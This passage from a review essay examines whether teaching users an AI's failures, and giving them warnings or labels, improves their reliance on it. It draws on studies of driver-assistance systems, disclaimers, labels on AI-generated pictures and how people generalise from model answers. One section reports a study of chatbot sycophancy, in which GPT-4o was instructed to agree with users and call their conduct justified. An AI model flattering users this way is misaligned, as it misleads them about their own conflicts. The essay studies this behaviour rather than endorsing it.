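The study had no untaught group, so it cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of seeing the questions a second time. The researchers recruited the participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants may have tried harder than strangers would, and some may have guessed what result the researchers hoped for.

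Stringham and colleagues dropped their plan to use online workers after a pilot in which they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task, even after rewriting the instructions. Mozannar and colleagues recruited from the same website for their 2023 study. They screened participants and included attention checks, but some participants may still have misunderstood the task, which could have hidden a benefit from the lessons.

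Stringham and colleagues also explain the earlier failure on exam questions in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They argue that IntegrAI's descriptions were too inaccurate to teach, but also that teaching the same descriptions worked once they changed the measure. Both can be true if people score well on the new measure by learning the descriptions, whether or not the descriptions are accurate. In that case, the study shows that people can learn what they are taught, but not that they end up with a better mental model of the AI.

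### Team accuracy or failure prediction

These weaknesses do not settle which outcome researchers should measure. Stringham and colleagues object to team accuracy because it combines two abilities: knowing that the AI will fail, and being able to do better oneself. Suppose a description fits some of the questions in a test. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on those questions, *h* the user's own accuracy on them, and *s* the share of them on which the lesson persuades the user to stop accepting the AI's answer. If both accuracies are the same across these questions, then:

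change in team accuracy on those questions = *s* × (*h* − *a*)

If *h* and *a* are equal, even a perfect lesson has no effect on accuracy. People working alone got 53% of the exam questions right in the 2023 study. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo got 45% of the questions right on the subjects in a description, and the lesson led users to answer half of those questions themselves. Accuracy on those questions would rise by 4 points. If they made up a third of the test, overall accuracy would rise by 1.3 points, too little for the study to have detected.

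A more recent experiment shows that people can reject an AI's wrong answer without being able to find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and gave some participants the AI's two most likely answers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 61% of these participants adopted it. Those who rejected it got only 28.9% of their answers right. Judged by team accuracy alone, most of their correct rejections would count as failures.

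Participants in the experiments could also choose only between the AI's answer and their own. At work, people may be able to ask a colleague, look something up or leave the question open. It can then be enough to know that the AI is likely to fail, so a test of team accuracy that excludes these options will underestimate the value of teaching. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that helping users who lack these options and cannot do the task themselves remains an unsolved problem.

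However, failure-prediction scores do not measure whether people act on what they know, so a good score does not mean that users accept fewer wrong answers. In the 2021 study, participants who had written correct lessons, and could still see them, often let the AI answer on topics where it always failed. Stringham and colleagues mention that a user may defer to a model they expect to be wrong if they are even less sure of their own answer.

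The measure also predates this dispute. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used seven hand-picked examples to teach online workers about an AI that answered questions about images. The examples made the workers better at detecting the AI's failures.

Even when a study measures what people do, a single score can conceal that they are catching fewer of the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, rose from 61.8% with the simplest presentation to 66.9% with the most detailed. But the share of incorrect advice that people overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The overall score still rose because people followed correct advice more often, and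 most of the advice was correct.

If a study measures only over-reliance, users who reject all of the model's advice get the best possible score, even if some of that advice is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* includes a table of measures in which 13 studies report over-reliance, but only eight of them also report under-reliance.

Researchers could avoid much of this dispute by measuring more than one outcome for each participant. They could ask participants to predict whether the AI will be right, then let them choose whether to use it, and compare both with the AI's actual answers. Reporting results separately for listed and unlisted inputs would also show whether a list changes how people treat the inputs it leaves out. None of the four experiments did all of this.

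### Newer studies mostly teach something else

As of December 2026, the only published replication of any of these experiments appears to be Stringham and colleagues' partial repetition of the exam-question study. All four experiments used either simulated AI systems or models that are now outdated. No experiment has yet shown whether people can learn a current chatbot's failures, which may be rarer and harder to describe.

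*From Use to Oversight* (2026) tested a broader kind of education. It asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in the assistant's suggestions to see whether people would catch them. A general explanation like this might make users more alert, but it does not identify the inputs that a particular system handles poorly.

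Training for professionals can be equally general. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with clinically significant mistakes inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

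The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The course did not fully protect the physicians, but because all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether they did better than untrained colleagues would have. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its 72 AI-trained physicians a prompt designed to discourage them from accepting ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations uncritically.

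*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues about a category of task from cues about an individual output, such as a disclaimer or highlighted text. It places Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions in the first group, along with a field experiment in which management consultants were trained in prompt engineering, although that training is much less specific than a list of failures.

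Ibrahim and colleagues recommend something closer to such a list. They point out that most users cannot interpret a benchmark score, and suggest that AI literacy programmes provide reports of how a model is likely to behave, to correct people's mistaken generalisations from one task to another. The moral-scenarios result suggests that such reports could also create new mistaken generalisations, so the people writing them would need to test how readers apply them to tasks the reports do not cover.

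### Why not fix the failures instead?

One objection to teaching users about failures is that developers should fix the failures they know about. A fix would protect every user, including those who never read the list of failures or forget it.

Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers often cannot fix a model cleanly, because they cannot edit a neural network's behaviour one rule at a time, as they might with ordinary software. The paper cites the risk of creating new faults, the cost of collecting more data, and a study in which developers avoided or limited updates for fear of breaking their models. It also notes that language models still failed basic logical tests years after developers learned of the problem. Descriptions of a model's failures would let people work with an imperfect system in the meantime.

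Logical tests are a much weaker example of model failure than they were in 2023, because current models almost always solved the logical deductions in Kelly and colleagues' test. Developers have fixed many known failures, but usually by releasing a new model with different weaknesses, some of which nobody has found yet.

What users learn about a model's failures can also become outdated when the model is replaced. Someone who had learned to avoid GPT-3.5-turbo on the five school mathematics curriculum standards where it was weak would be needlessly cautious about at least four of them after switching to GPT-4o. Cabrera and colleagues see updates as a further reason to describe failures to users, because developers could issue a new list with each new model. That would help only if users read the new list and unlearned the old one, and none of the experiments tested this.

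The objection is most convincing when a developer can choose between repairing a failure and describing it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, or a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot, cannot retrain the model. They have to decide whether to rely on the version they have, and a description could help them decide even if a repair is on its way.

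## Experiments with omitted limits, changed emphasis and general warnings

Driving researchers have varied what a description leaves out to see how the omission affects people, which none of the teaching experiments did. They studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers need to know when to take over.

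### A description without the known problems

Beggiato and Krems (2013) wrote three descriptions of the same cruise control. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. They gave each description to 17 drivers, who then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the results.

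With experience, the beliefs of the two misinformed groups moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same problems as everyone else. It started lower among drivers who expected invented problems, but also rose. It fell among drivers given the idealised description and did not recover. Singer and Jenness (2020) note in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* that this last group ended with the lowest trust of the three.

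The experiment measured behaviour as well as trust. Participants worked on a visual side task during every drive, and Beggiato assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it. The correctly informed drivers cut back in situations that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only on later drives, after they had met the problem once, and on a real road that first encounter could cause a crash.

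Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, also found that what experienced users believed about the system, but not how much they trusted it, influenced how they reacted when it failed. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.

Beggiato and Krems compared a complete list of failures with an idealised description that mentioned none. They found that people are worse prepared for problems nobody has told them about, but they did not test whether naming some problems makes people less careful about the others, which is the danger of a partial list. The drivers also covered the same track each time, so they may have remembered where the system had trouble without learning to recognise that kind of situation elsewhere.

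Beggiato concludes that more information is better in the long run, because warnings about invented problems lowered trust only at first. That conclusion may not hold for AI systems that people can choose not to use. A driver who expects a problem on a certain kind of road still drives on it and sees that nothing goes wrong. Someone who reads that a chatbot is bad at contracts may never give it one, and so never learn that the warning was false.

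### Limits that drivers read about but never met

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers first read the owner's manual, including its description of the system's limits, and then drove the same route on a real road ten times in two months.

Trust and acceptance grew quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km per person. Limits that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their understanding of the system. Drivers ended the study with stable, fairly high trust and a less complete picture of where the system could fail.

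The study had no comparison group, and people forget much of what they read in a manual anyway. The simulator experiment gives some reason to think that experience matters as well as time. Drivers never encountered the invented problems, and their belief in them also faded. By the second drive, these drivers were already less cautious in the situations where the problems were supposed to occur.

Forgetting an invented problem makes a driver's beliefs more accurate, but a driver who has had no trouble can't tell an invented problem from a rare one. If a real problem occurs on one drive in 100, a driver has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of encountering it in ten drives, and would need 69 drives to have an even chance.

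Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, for instance on the car's display, although neither study tested reminders. Reminders would have to be frequent enough to prevent forgetting but not so frequent that drivers stopped reading them.

### The same facts with a different emphasis

Drivers can also form false beliefs when a description omits nothing important. Singer and Jenness trained 90 people to use Super Cruise, a system in a Cadillac that steers, accelerates and brakes on certain motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

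Half of the participants learned about a system called "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. In each half, some participants received a booklet, some a video and some a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same safety information and nothing false. But the AutonoDrive booklet included a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the section on limits quickly and in a flat voice.

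Participants then drove about 31 miles with a researcher beside them. They answered questions before and after the drive, and cameras recorded their hands and feet.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before the drive that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not react to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
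| Time with hands away from the wheel, all recorded stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all recorded stretches | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back control | 6% | 23% |

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to keep watching the road and be ready to steer or brake. Yet in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid a collision. Knowing the general rule about paying attention had not given them an accurate understanding of the system's limits.

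The time drivers spent with their hands off the wheel shows confidence in the system, but it is not over-reliance in itself, because the system allows hands-free driving. How drivers responded when the system switched off is closer to a test of over-reliance. This happened without advance warning near the end of the motorway, and drivers had to notice the alert and take the wheel.

The evidence for a difference in slow responses is weak, although the difference looks large. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether drivers took over within four seconds (p = 0.22). The researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short, and some drivers may have waited for that instruction. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the study, states in a fact sheet that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer,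 but does not mention the non-significant test.

The type of training did significantly affect results on the four-second test (p = 0.043). People who had watched a researcher demonstrate the system were the least likely to respond in time. They also rated their training as more useful for learning to switch the system on than people who had watched the video did. A demonstration is a good way to teach people which buttons to press, but it also shows them the system working for several miles without trouble.

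The study can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of the photographs, wording and tone of voice. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system, so noticing that a name exaggerates may not be enough to correct for it.

Singer and Jenness also describe a 2018 German simulator experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler introduced a more advanced driving system in ways meant to raise or lower trust. Drivers in the high-trust group looked away from the road more, took longer to respond in an emergency and were more likely to crash. This supports the idea that how a system is introduced can affect safety, although drivers in the simulator faced no real danger.

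A list of every known weakness could therefore still leave users overconfident if it appeared under an impressive name or below a page of success stories. Error coverage doesn't measure how prominently a list describes each failure.

### What a trouble-free drive teaches

Singer and Jenness's groups differed significantly on all eight questions about collisions before the drive, but on only three afterwards. The differences shrank because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the questions, not because the AutonoDrive group had learned the system's limits. The AutonoDrive group's answers to these questions did not change significantly.

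Other answers became less accurate. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly believed the system would slow for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. AutonoDrive participants became more confident the system could handle heavy rain, heavy snow and unlit roads at night, although every drive took place in dry weather and daylight.

This result differs from that of the simulator experiment, in which beliefs became more accurate with practice. Singer and Jenness suggest that their participants rarely met anything that could confirm or disprove their beliefs. Beggiato and Krems's track included situations that the cruise control couldn't handle, so drivers found out about them. It would explain both results if experience corrects beliefs only about the limits it exposes, while success elsewhere makes people more confident in general.

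The experiments differed in other ways, including the type of system, the number of drives and the use of a real road, and nobody has varied only whether drivers encounter a limit. But the road study supports the same conclusion, because its drivers' beliefs about limits they hadn't encountered became less accurate over ten drives.

Omitting a rare failure from a description may therefore do more lasting harm than omitting a common one. Users will soon discover the common failure themselves, perhaps after it has caused some harm, but they may grow more confident for months before they encounter the rare one.

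### Reminders to check the answer

A general warning that an AI system can make mistakes doesn't show users which kinds of cases the system gets wrong, but the warning might prompt them to check answers they would otherwise have accepted.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a general warning. They asked 400 online workers two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and two questions about the number of beans in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers controlled how often the advice was wrong, which was about half the time for the logic questions. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know the user's full situation.

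On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed correct advice 66% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time. People with the reminder followed correct advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time. These rates exclude cases where a participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. Dividing the rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice gives a score for appropriate reliance, which rose from 1.17 without the reminder to 1.62 with it (p = 0.04).

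This is the best result for a general warning among these experiments, because the warning reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The result is also fragile, since Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with the control group, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017. Final answers were not significantly more accurate with the reminder than without it.

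The reminder didn't clearly help on the bean task. The rate at which participants adopted bad estimates almost completely fell from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02). They also adopted fewer good estimates, 39% instead of 47%, although that difference could be due to chance. The score for appropriate reliance did not improve significantly under any of three definitions.

This may be because readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. If so, a reminder to verify helps only when users have a way to do it. The shopkeeper could walk back to the shelf and count her mugs, but someone looking at a photograph of a distant warehouse couldn't do the same.

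Each participant saw the reminder at most four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears with every answer, including the correct ones. Their participants also had to answer every question themselves before seeing the advice, which probably made them think harder than people who ask a chatbot first.

### A warning about flattery

A warning can also describe a general tendency of the AI system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users even when the users are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

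One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong". The third added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's interest in using it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither banner significantly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

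The researchers conclude that warnings change how people view the AI but not how much it influences them. The data support the first claim better than the second. Before the experiment, the researchers defined a meaningful benefit as at least 0.15 standard deviations. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the 95% confidence interval excluded benefits of that size.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
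|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief that one was right | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Increase in willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

By that rule, the experiment ruled out a meaningful benefit in only one of these four cases. The estimated reductions in belief in being right, 0.08 and 0.09, are also close to some of the effects on perception. For example, both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. The reductions in trust are significant and the reductions in belief are not, but the paper doesn't test whether the effects on perception and influence differ from each other. The warnings may have had a small effect on both.

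The experiment also didn't measure who was in the right, so it can't show how often people relied on bad advice. Some participants may have behaved well and had no reason to apologise. But the researchers instructed the chatbot to defend everyone, so users couldn't tell from its support whether they deserved it.

Even users who fully believed the second banner would have had trouble using it. They consulted the chatbot to find out whether they were wrong, but they would have needed to know that already to recognize when its agreement was false.

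### Disclaimers that readers took for honesty

A warning could even increase trust if readers admire the company or the AI for admitting its faults. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some of which carried a disclaimer. In written answers, some participants described the disclaimer as a sign of honesty or self-awareness. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

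These comments show that the reaction occurs, but not how common it is. The ratings don't show this either, because the paper does not compare trust in passages with and without a disclaimer. Participants did rate how much they thought the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, and placement had no significant effect. The 3.12 average suggests that many participants misunderstood the question or answered without much thought, since there was no disclaimer to influence them.

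Todkar also suggests that people overlook banners, because the banner above the AI passages had an average influence score of 3.11, practically the same as the score for passages with no disclaimer. However, the study did not measure whether anyone looked at the banner. Banners did change people's perceptions in the much larger experiment on sycophancy, so at least some readers notice them.

### What labels on some items do to the rest

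A general warning applies equally to every answer, whereas a failure list marks some items and leaves others unmarked, like fact-checkers' warnings on certain news headlines. Pennycook and colleagues found evidence that people trust unlabelled content more when other content carries warnings, an "implied truth effect" that their model predicts.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. If failure lists have a similar effect, a note that the list is incomplete may not prevent it.

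The most relevant experiment on AI material tested labels on AI-generated pictures. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated picture, and participants judged whether the claim was true. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated picture, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

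The labels showed only where a picture came from, not whether the claim beside it was true. Participants still used them to judge the claims. With labels present, they were better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures, but also more likely to reject true claims with these pictures. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures (p = 0.002), which had no label in the correctly labelled group.

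Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity, a score where zero means no ability to tell them apart, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.046). Even so, about three quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

This looks like the implied truth effect, but if people took a missing label as a sign of truth, they should also have been more likely to believe true claims with human-made pictures. The experiment found no such change (p = 0.74). Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that labels drew people's attention to AI-generated pictures and away from other kinds of misinformation.

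The third group gives a rough idea of what happens when labels are incomplete. One third of the AI-generated pictures in this group had no label, and participants were worse at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures than participants who saw every label. Part of this difference is due to the missing labels being useful cues, so the result does not show that incomplete labels are worse than none.

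Other studies of AI labels give mixed results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi found that labelling some news headlines as AI-generated had no effect on unlabelled ones. They suggest that misleading pictures and misleading text may affect people differently. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an article's AI label on a representative sample of UK adults. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

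The wording of a label may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that distinguishes labels about how content was made from labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the latter were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. The equivalent for a failure list is to state that the AI often gets a kind of question wrong. A vaguer note that it handles such questions differently would leave users to guess what that means for their own question.

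These experiments do not closely resemble a user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer, because the labels marked posts that participants had not asked for, and most labels described where the content came from. Cabrera and colleagues tested a more similar situation by placing failure descriptions beside some items and not others, but their results for the items without descriptions were inconclusive.

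Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built a tool that uses a language model to highlight faulty arguments in online comments. Users see a description that gives its detection accuracy as 84%. The same problem could arise here, because a reader could take an unhighlighted comment as sound when the model had merely missed the fault. The study's 18 participants said the tool made them more attentive, and the paper lists the implied truth effect among the concerns about it. The researchers did not measure whether people believed unhighlighted comments more than they would have without the tool.

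## Experiments on what users infer from the answers they see

Most chatbot users have no failure list or labels, only the answers they have received so far. We can treat these answers as a small dataset with gaps. The shopkeeper's dataset contains a tax rule and a page of statistics, but no photographs. She may also have graded some answers wrongly, because she counted an answer as right if it looked right.

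Like the drivers, users can go a long time without meeting a rare failure. They therefore have to generalize from the answers they have seen to guess how the model will do on almost everything they might ask next.

### How one answer changes beliefs about another question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a formal definition of this guesswork. Let *b*(*x* | *f*) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. The person then sees how the model answers a different question, *x*′. The human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is the person's belief about *x* after seeing that answer. The effect of the answer is the difference between the two beliefs:

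change in belief = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

The researchers measured these changes in a survey of online workers. The questions came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. Each worker estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw an answer to another question, and then gave a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task.

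In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers to one question did not change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and drew most of the later pairs from those. The full set of judgements therefore overstates how often an answer changes people's beliefs.

When people did change their minds, the changes were fairly predictable. BERT predicted which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A formula that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly scored 0.60, so the content of the questions matters too. BERT's predictions suggest, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom does not affect what people expect of a model's arithmetic.

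Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People are unlikely to revise their expectations for a hard chemistry question if a model gets a basic question about colours right, but are more likely to if it gets the basic question wrong. Chatbot users who don't notice an error will miss this more informative evidence.

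### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show why these inferences matter. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but fails at everything else. Another answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question.

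A user may correctly conclude that the first model can do only arithmetic, and use it for nothing else. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, and also give it single-variable calculus. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly, while the second answers 200 of its 300 correctly, an accuracy of only 67%.

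Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does, because the second model also gives 100 more right answers. In the assembly-line game, a right answer from the AI earned 4 cents and a wrong one lost 16. With those payoffs, the first model would earn the user $4.00 and the second would lose $8.00.

The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question that another answers correctly, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows that some way of choosing questions would make the better model perform worse, but not that people choose questions that way.

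To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models, all released by the end of 2023, with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. They scored each model on how well those expectations matched its answers. For users who would rely on a model if they were more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For users who needed to be 99% confident because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, 0.379 compared with 0.392.

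The researchers conclude that larger models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca was only 0.013, and the scores came from a sample of 500 question pairs, so the gap could be due to chance.

At the 99% setting, the score is a weighted average in which each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. It is therefore close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, people would give either model just over a 60% chance of being right, and GPT-4 a slightly higher chance than the other. Making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score, so a cautious user might still be better off with it.

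Still, a larger model plausibly raises people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong, because it gives more right answers. In the survey, people who saw a right answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a basic sum. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, solved the economics problem but got the sum wrong. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current models.

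### Judging AI by what people find hard

The calculus example illustrates what researchers call the jagged frontier, in which AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, credit the term to a 2023 study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that current models still have such a frontier.

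Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do. They start from how people judge each other. We tend to assume that a person has a certain level of ability in a subject and that its questions range from easy to hard. Failing an easy question is then strong evidence of low ability, because even weak students get it right, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

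Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge AI in the same way, with human difficulty standing in for the difficulty they can't observe:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

Here *λ* is the degree of projection. It is 0 if people ignore human difficulty and 1 if they rely on it entirely.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured how difficult each question was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult the questions were for people. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten questions each, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

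| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |

People's average prediction of ChatGPT's accuracy was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. These errors would tend to make users over-rely on ChatGPT for easy questions and under-rely on it for hard ones, and asking only about its overall accuracy would not reveal them.

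Participants next saw whether ChatGPT had solved one question, which was very easy or very hard for humans. They then revised their prediction for a different question. A success raised their expectations by about 13 percentage points more if the question was hard than if it was easy. A failure lowered them by about 5 points more if the question was easy than if it was hard. These figures combine the published effect of difficulty with the average gap between the easy and hard questions.

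How hard a question was for humans was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right, so it should not have affected how much people learned from the result. By that standard, people lost too much confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy question and gained too much when it answered a hard one correctly. But the experiment only compared these two reactions and did not establish how large either should have been. The predictions were also always about very hard questions, on which people tended to underestimate ChatGPT. Seeing it answer a hard question correctly may therefore have made their predictions more accurate, although the same increase in confidence would have been a mistake for easy questions.

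Most users know little about how an AI system works or what its training data contained, so how hard a task is for humans may be their best guide to how hard it is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection irrational. How badly it misleads users depends on the system and the task.

### Using AI for everything or nothing

As with the false warning about contracts, people who avoid an AI never see the answers that could change their minds. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, people who project completely can also end up using an AI for too much. If they see it beat humans at hard tasks, they conclude that it has more ability and must beat them at easy tasks too. Such people would never settle on using AI for only the hard tasks or only the easy ones, even when that would be best.

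The researchers tested this in a 2025 revision of their paper. Participants could assign school mathematics problems to an AI or to a random person. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants practised on 60 problems, choosing who should solve each one and seeing whether the chosen solver succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten easy and ten hard problems.

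The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as Morgan, with a human-like logo, and to 58 others as a "black box", avoiding human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The researchers take this as evidence that a human-like presentation makes people project more. The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

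An earlier sample of 309 people also showed fewer people choosing the black box for everything, but it did not show more of them making the best choice, which was to use the AI only for hard problems. Many had misjudged which problems humans found harder, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level in the later sample.

In this experiment, using the AI for all 20 problems would solve 13.2 of them on average, compared with 14.4 if the AI did only the hard ones and 10.1 if people did everything. Over-reliance was therefore a much smaller mistake than under-reliance, but that would change if the AI were worse at easy tasks.

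### Mistakes that no person would make

Outside mathematics, people may judge an AI's mistake by how strange it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that a person has checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

One parent asked which brand of car seat was best. An answer about where to install a car seat and one about brands of baby food would both be useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents rated the two answers equally unhelpful but found one misunderstanding more reasonable.

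The researchers then showed five conversations to 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three helpful answers, followed by two unhelpful ones. For about half the participants, the unhelpful answers were reasonable misunderstandings, and for the others they were strange ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles.

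| | Reasonable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust in Dewey also fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. The choice of link is the stronger behavioural result because the figures for later use represent only about 15 and 6 people.

This experiment is the best evidence that projection affects what people do outside a laboratory task, but it doesn't show that those who avoided Dewey were wrong to. Parents generally found Dewey's answers useful, which suggests that those who avoided it relied on it too little. But they could read good articles instead, and the experiment did not test whether a chatbot that makes stranger mistakes also makes more mistakes overall.

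### No clear effect when people bid for an AI tool

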